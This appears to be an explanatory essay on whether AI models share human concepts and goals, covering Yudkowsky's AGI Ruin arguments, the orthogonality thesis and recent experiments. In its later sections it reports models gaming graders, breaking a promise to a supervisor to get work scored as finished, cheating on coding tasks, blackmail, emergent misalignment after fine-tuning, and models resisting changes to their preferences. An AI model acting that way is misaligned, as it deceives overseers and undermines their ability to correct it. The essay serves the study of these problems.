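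His example of a reflective concept was "easy to understand". He suggested that an AI might have no such concept, because easiness isn't in the environment and the AI has nothing like effort. It might instead have categories for how well each of seven kinds of method works on a problem. He allowed that this concept might be general enough to have a match. But he counted human values and corrigibility as heavily reflective, and people working on AI safety care most about those concepts.

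It is not obvious which concepts are reflective. A list of examples in the discussion included "appealing" but excluded "apple", "gluon" and "marriage". Someone objected that a priest might say a couple with an annulment had never been married, while other people would say they had, so the concept of marriage seems to depend on who is using it. Another participant asked why human values should be especially hard for an outsider to understand, since an outsider could simply describe what humans care about, as a zoologist would with any other animal. One answer was that many human values are about our inner states, such as being happy or in pain, and about having some control over our future.

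One commenter compared the new forecast with Lethality 33 and called the differences stark. In 2022, Yudkowsky called the AI "utterly alien" and said nothing in it would translate well. In 2024, he expected it to have recognisable thoughts about electrons, and said the overlap elsewhere would depend on the kind of concept. The commenter wasn't sure that Yudkowsky had changed his mind. He had not announced a change, the 2024 forecast was a quick reply, and in the preamble to *AGI Ruin* he had said he was "not particularly happy with this list". Still, the two claims conflict, because someone who expects to find recognisable thoughts about electrons can't also hold that nothing inside would translate well. The later claim is also better, because it predicts where the overlap between human and AI concepts should end.

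Wentworth replied about a year and a half later that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" internally the way we do, but might still need the human version of the concept to predict humans. He wrote that we shouldn't expect it to care about such concepts or apply them to itself as we would, though we might still be able to use them. He also doubted that reflective concepts matter much for the first jobs he would want a strong AI to do, which are mostly science and engineering. And he now suspected that corrigible behaviour isn't really reflective, even though Yudkowsky's description of it is. That description asks an AI to imagine building another AI while prone to error.

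Lugoloobi and Russell's probe results fit Wentworth's distinction fairly well. The models' vectors contained clear information about how hard problems are for people, but much less about how hard they are for language models, and this second signal improved little with model size. When Lugoloobi and Russell trained one small model further on mathematics, the signal for human difficulty grew stronger and the signal for model difficulty weakened. So the models do have something like our concept of difficulty, but the difficulty they track seems to be difficulty for people.

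An AI can have a concept of how people think without thinking that way itself. Wentworth gives the extreme example of an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its model would contain simulated people and their concepts, but the AI would never use those concepts in its own reasoning, and anyone instructing it would have to express the instruction in terms of quantum fields. A sceptic in the discussion replied that such an AI would need our concepts to talk to us or pass a physics exam. Wentworth answered that it might not, since it could simulate which sounds would lead to which results and make those sounds. He was playing devil's advocate and doesn't expect real systems to work like this.

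Another commenter argued that an AI whose concepts had nothing in common with ours couldn't read our books, so it would have to rebuild science from scratch, which would take a long time. The quantum AI avoids this delay only because it has unlimited computing power. Human concepts would let a machine with limited computing power predict people and use their writing with little computation.

But human concepts may not remain the best ones. Another participant accepted that powerful AIs will understand people perfectly well, but thought they will stop using our concepts themselves, because predicting the world much more accurately than we do would require different ones. Similarly, physicists can still solve a mechanics problem as Newton would, but they know the result is an approximation. If AI changes in the same way, the similarity of today's systems to people is a poor guide to much stronger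 systems, although those systems might be able to explain themselves in our terms.

Yudkowsky still uses the word "alien". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that AIs steer in alien directions that only mostly coincide with being helpful. That claim is about goals, not concepts. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* stress that people grow modern AIs instead of crafting them, so many ordinary assumptions about machines fail. Others use the word too. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton used that phrase to the Guardian, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, discusses a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. These warnings are about where AI is heading and don't settle how a model divides the world into concepts.

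The experiments have mostly tested the concepts on which Yudkowsky now expects agreement. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* uses "dog", "car" and "tree" to explain how researchers measure similarity. Most of the other evidence concerns photographs, everyday objects, molecules and the subject matter of short texts. There are few results for more reflective concepts, and they are mixed. Hong and colleagues found that emotion was one of the worst matches and that larger models did not clearly improve on it, as Yudkowsky would predict. But animacy was also a poor match, and whether something is alive is mostly a fact about the world. Human difficulty, which is close to his own example, was easy to find. None of these experiments tested corrigibility, or what it would mean for an AI to respect someone's wishes.

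## Do shared representations mean shared goals?

Even if the convergence objection succeeded completely, and every strong AI divided the world into exactly the same concepts as people do, an AI could still have different goals from ours. Yudkowsky explained why in item 21 of *AGI Ruin*, two years before the Platonic representation hypothesis appeared.

### Reality corrects beliefs, not goals

When a system has a wrong belief, it makes wrong predictions, "reality hits back", as Yudkowsky writes in item 21, and training corrects the belief. A wrong goal need not cause wrong predictions. A delivery robot might learn to want its sensor to register a parcel on the doormat, when its makers wanted customers to get their parcels. If both goals lead to the same behaviour in every test, no test result counts against the wrong one. Even if the robot then learned everything about doormats, customers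 and sensors, it would only get better at fooling the sensor. Yudkowsky concludes that once a system's abilities start to carry over to new situations, they carry over further than its good behaviour does.

Item 21 of *AGI Ruin* predicts that AI models of the world will converge. Despite some tension, this is compatible with Lethality 33's claim that AI thoughts are alien, because different concepts can produce the same answers about the environment. A physicist can predict a pendulum's swing from the forces on it or from its energy, and get the same result. An AI could likewise be right about everything we are right about while using concepts nobody has thought of. Lethality 33 is then a bet that there are many good ways to divide up the world, and that AI will settle on one far from ours. The evidence of shared broad categories counts against that bet, but it is also what item 21 would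 lead us to expect.

The more general orthogonality thesis, in MIRI's version, holds that intelligence can in principle serve any "compact" goal, roughly one with a short description, because the same reasoning about how to achieve a goal works for any goal. Pressman, setting out Yudkowsky's case, splits intelligence into predicting what will happen and searching for actions that lead to a goal. Neither ability by itself makes a system kind, since people have trained language models that are not kind, and chess programs search very well with no notion of kindness.

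The thesis is only about what is possible, not about which goals training tends to produce or whether all goals are equally easy to instil. It would still be true if every AI ever built turned out to be kind. To show that unkind AI is likely and not just possible, Yudkowsky needs the further claim that aiming an AI at the right goal is very hard.

### Two agents with the same picture of the world

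Two agents can share a representation and still have different goals. For example, they might both describe every plan by the same two numbers, one for how much it improves human welfare and one for how many paperclips it makes. Plan A is (3, 1) and plan B is (1, 3). Each agent scores a plan by multiplying the two numbers by its own weights and adding the results, so agents with different weights can prefer different plans.

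- The first agent has weights (1, 0). It scores A at 3 and B at 1, and picks A.
- The second agent has weights (0, 1). It scores A at 1 and B at 3, and picks B.

The two agents have identical representations. Their mutual nearest-neighbour score would be the maximum of 1 on any collection of plans, because the score depends only on the descriptions, not the weights. An agent with weights (u, v) prefers A when 3u + v > u + 3v, which simplifies to u > v. Agents with weights (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) therefore choose opposite plans, even though they have the same representations and nearly the same goals.

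Real networks don't separate describing from choosing as neatly as this example does. The example also assumes that an agent tracks human welfare even though it has no interest in it. That assumption is reasonable for an AI that works among people, since people resist plans that hurt them and the AI would need to predict their resistance.

Pressman, who argued for convergence, accepts that models could agree about the universe and still "diverge in their goal heads", meaning their last layers, so a paperclip maximiser would remain possible. But he doubts that the first AGIs will be like that. His doubts began with constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to judge and revise its answers using a written set of principles.

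### Pointing an AI at a goal

If many goals are possible, it matters a great deal whether builders can choose one. Yudkowsky doubts that machine learning can reliably point an AI in "any builder-intended direction whatsoever," and he told Wentworth that this doubt is separate from his worry about alien concepts.

Items 17 to 20 of MIRI's copy of the list explain why. Training scores a system's outward behaviour, and nobody has a general method for putting a particular aim inside the system or checking that it is there. The scores are also unreliable, because human raters make predictable mistakes and fooling them can earn a better score than doing the job well. An AI with a good concept of honesty might therefore learn to produce whatever its raters mistake for honesty.

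Wentworth replied that he and Yudkowsky probably don't disagree much about this, since he doesn't expect ordinary training to aim an AI reliably either. He has more hope for techniques such as "retargeting the search", in which researchers find the part of a network that searches for plans and replace its target with a concept they have located elsewhere in the network. This would work only if the network had the right concept in a form researchers could find, and convergence might make that more likely.

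### What a model of human values is good for

Another participant in that discussion argued that any AI that predicts people well should represent their values, even ones they struggle to put into words, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. Similarly, someone predicting which mistakes students will make in a mathematics exam does better if they know the right answers. The participant saw no reason why the AI's own goals should resemble those values, but thought researchers might one day read the values out of the network and use them as a target. A sceptic objected that what people say they value often conflicts with what they do, so there may be no coherent values to read out.

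In 2024, a LessWrong contributor went further and reversed the conclusion of item 21, arguing that good values might carry over to new situations more readily than ability does. The contributor granted that physics may not correct a bad goal, but argued that human writing is full of information about values, which a model trained on it learns with almost no extra effort. The contributor also argued that judging is easier than doing, since small children know what they want long before they can get it.

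Knowing what people value is weak evidence of sharing their goals. Con artists, for example, know very well what their victims value. But the argument from shared representations to shared goals is stronger for language models, because a model that learns to continue human text also learns to produce the behaviour in it, and developers can then reward the behaviour they like.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, look instead at how models have misbehaved. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour as signs of alien drives, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and antisemitic outbursts by Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that such misbehaviour is rare and "distinctly human, not alien".

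They also reject the comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every weight in the network. They think a human upbringing is a closer parallel. For example, someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that preferences don't have to be alien to be dangerous. A single person with superhuman intelligence and ordinary selfishness could be a disaster.

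### Same knowledge, different conduct

Some of the best evidence comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, according to Nadaf (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect. Both sets of insecure code had the same flaws, so the difference seems to come from the intention the examples implied.

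Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A rise from 50% to 75% gives 0.5, because the rate got worse by half as much as it could have. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Deception rose most consistently. Copies fine-tuned on the same questions with good answers hardly changed.

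Domingues and colleagues also tested the models on science questions, arithmetic problems and instruction following. Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original scores. Gemma-3-12B gained 1.3 points, yet its figure for deception was 0.587. This resembles changing the weights in the two-agent example while leaving the descriptions alone. However, test scores are only a rough guide to what a model represents. Ministral lost 6.7 points, so some of its bad behaviour may be due to general damage, and Qwen3.8 may have been unaffected only because the fine-tuning method did not reach part of its unusual design.

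Other researchers looked inside models for the cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature that steers a model towards misalignment and is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) traces similar features in four models to web text about villains and domination. Strengthening just one of these features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

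Nadaf found a related structure in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read the same answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one, and recorded how its vectors differed. Removing those differences throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned behavior. The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it isn't yet a practical fix.

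These results support Barnett and colleagues, because the villain seems to come from our own stories. But they also show why having human concepts doesn't guarantee that a model will be kind. A model trained on human writing learns about villains as well as heroes, and a little further training can change which of them it imitates. Researchers could find and suppress the villain concept, though, because it was familiar.

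It is less clear whether such a model has acquired a lasting goal. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and sound financial advice. It seemed to recover after about 40 sound examples and then to resist a second round of risky ones. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model no longer resisted the second round. In Nadaf's own experiments, insecure code presented as educational produced slightly more misaligned answers (4.5–8.0%) than ordinary insecure code (1.8–5.2%), the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found. Some of these tests may be measuring changes in style more than changes in aims.

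### Knowing what the developers want

A better test of a goal is to change what a model believes about how to achieve it, and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to models trained by reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and the behaviour that scored well is strengthened. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behaviour doesn't show which it has learned as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

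Højmark and colleagues tested whose wishes a model follows by fine-tuning two copies of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and an OpenAI leadership that preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on the preferences, so any difference between the copies should show whether the model follows the grader or the leadership.

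The method was first tried on three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. This is close to the two-agent example, since all three began as the same model and read the same documents. On short programming tasks, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. The method was less reliable in other tests, and in three of them the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

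They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, but only 9% of the time after reading the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

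In one transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the late model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then decided to break its promise because graders usually check whether the work is finished. So the model had a usable concept of what its developers wanted but acted against their wishes. The experiment also depends on shared concepts, because Højmark and colleagues expect any capable model to have its own notions of a user, a developer and a grader.

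The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the models' beliefs. But there are signs of the same tendency elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. This makes such behaviour harder to dismiss as rare. Højmark and colleagues also warn that much more reinforcement learning could reshape a model's concepts into ones that ordinary text can't express well, which would revive the worry behind Lethality 33.

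### Do preferences converge as well?

Shared representations might still make shared goals more likely. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. From the choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number for how much the model favours it. Their formula for the probability that a model picks x over y is

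P(x over y) = Φ[ (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ]

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns the result into a probability. If the model likes both equally, the probability is 0.5. If μ is higher by 1 for x and each σ² is 0.5, it is about 0.84.

More capable models made choices that fitted this formula better, and their utilities were more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the cause, and compare the result to the convergence of representations. This gives some support to the idea that models with a similar picture of the world will have similar preferences. It doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis, which leaves open whether training favours some goals over others.

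The models' preferences were converging with one another, but not necessarily with ours. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were more opposed to future changes in their preferences, but also more averse to gaining power by force.

The models stated these preferences when they had to answer "A" or "B", with no option for indifference. On open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility a little over 60% of the time, so the estimates only partly predict their other answers. They are even weaker evidence of what a model would do when acting on its own.

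Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences by retraining it to match a simulated citizens' assembly, based on profiles from US census data. The model's political bias fell, including in scenarios outside the training data. This was a modest success at moving a model towards chosen preferences, and it was easier because the model already understood the outcomes it had to rank. Yudkowsky worries about a much harder case, in which preferences instilled during safe training must persist once the system is powerful enough to overrule the people who trained it.
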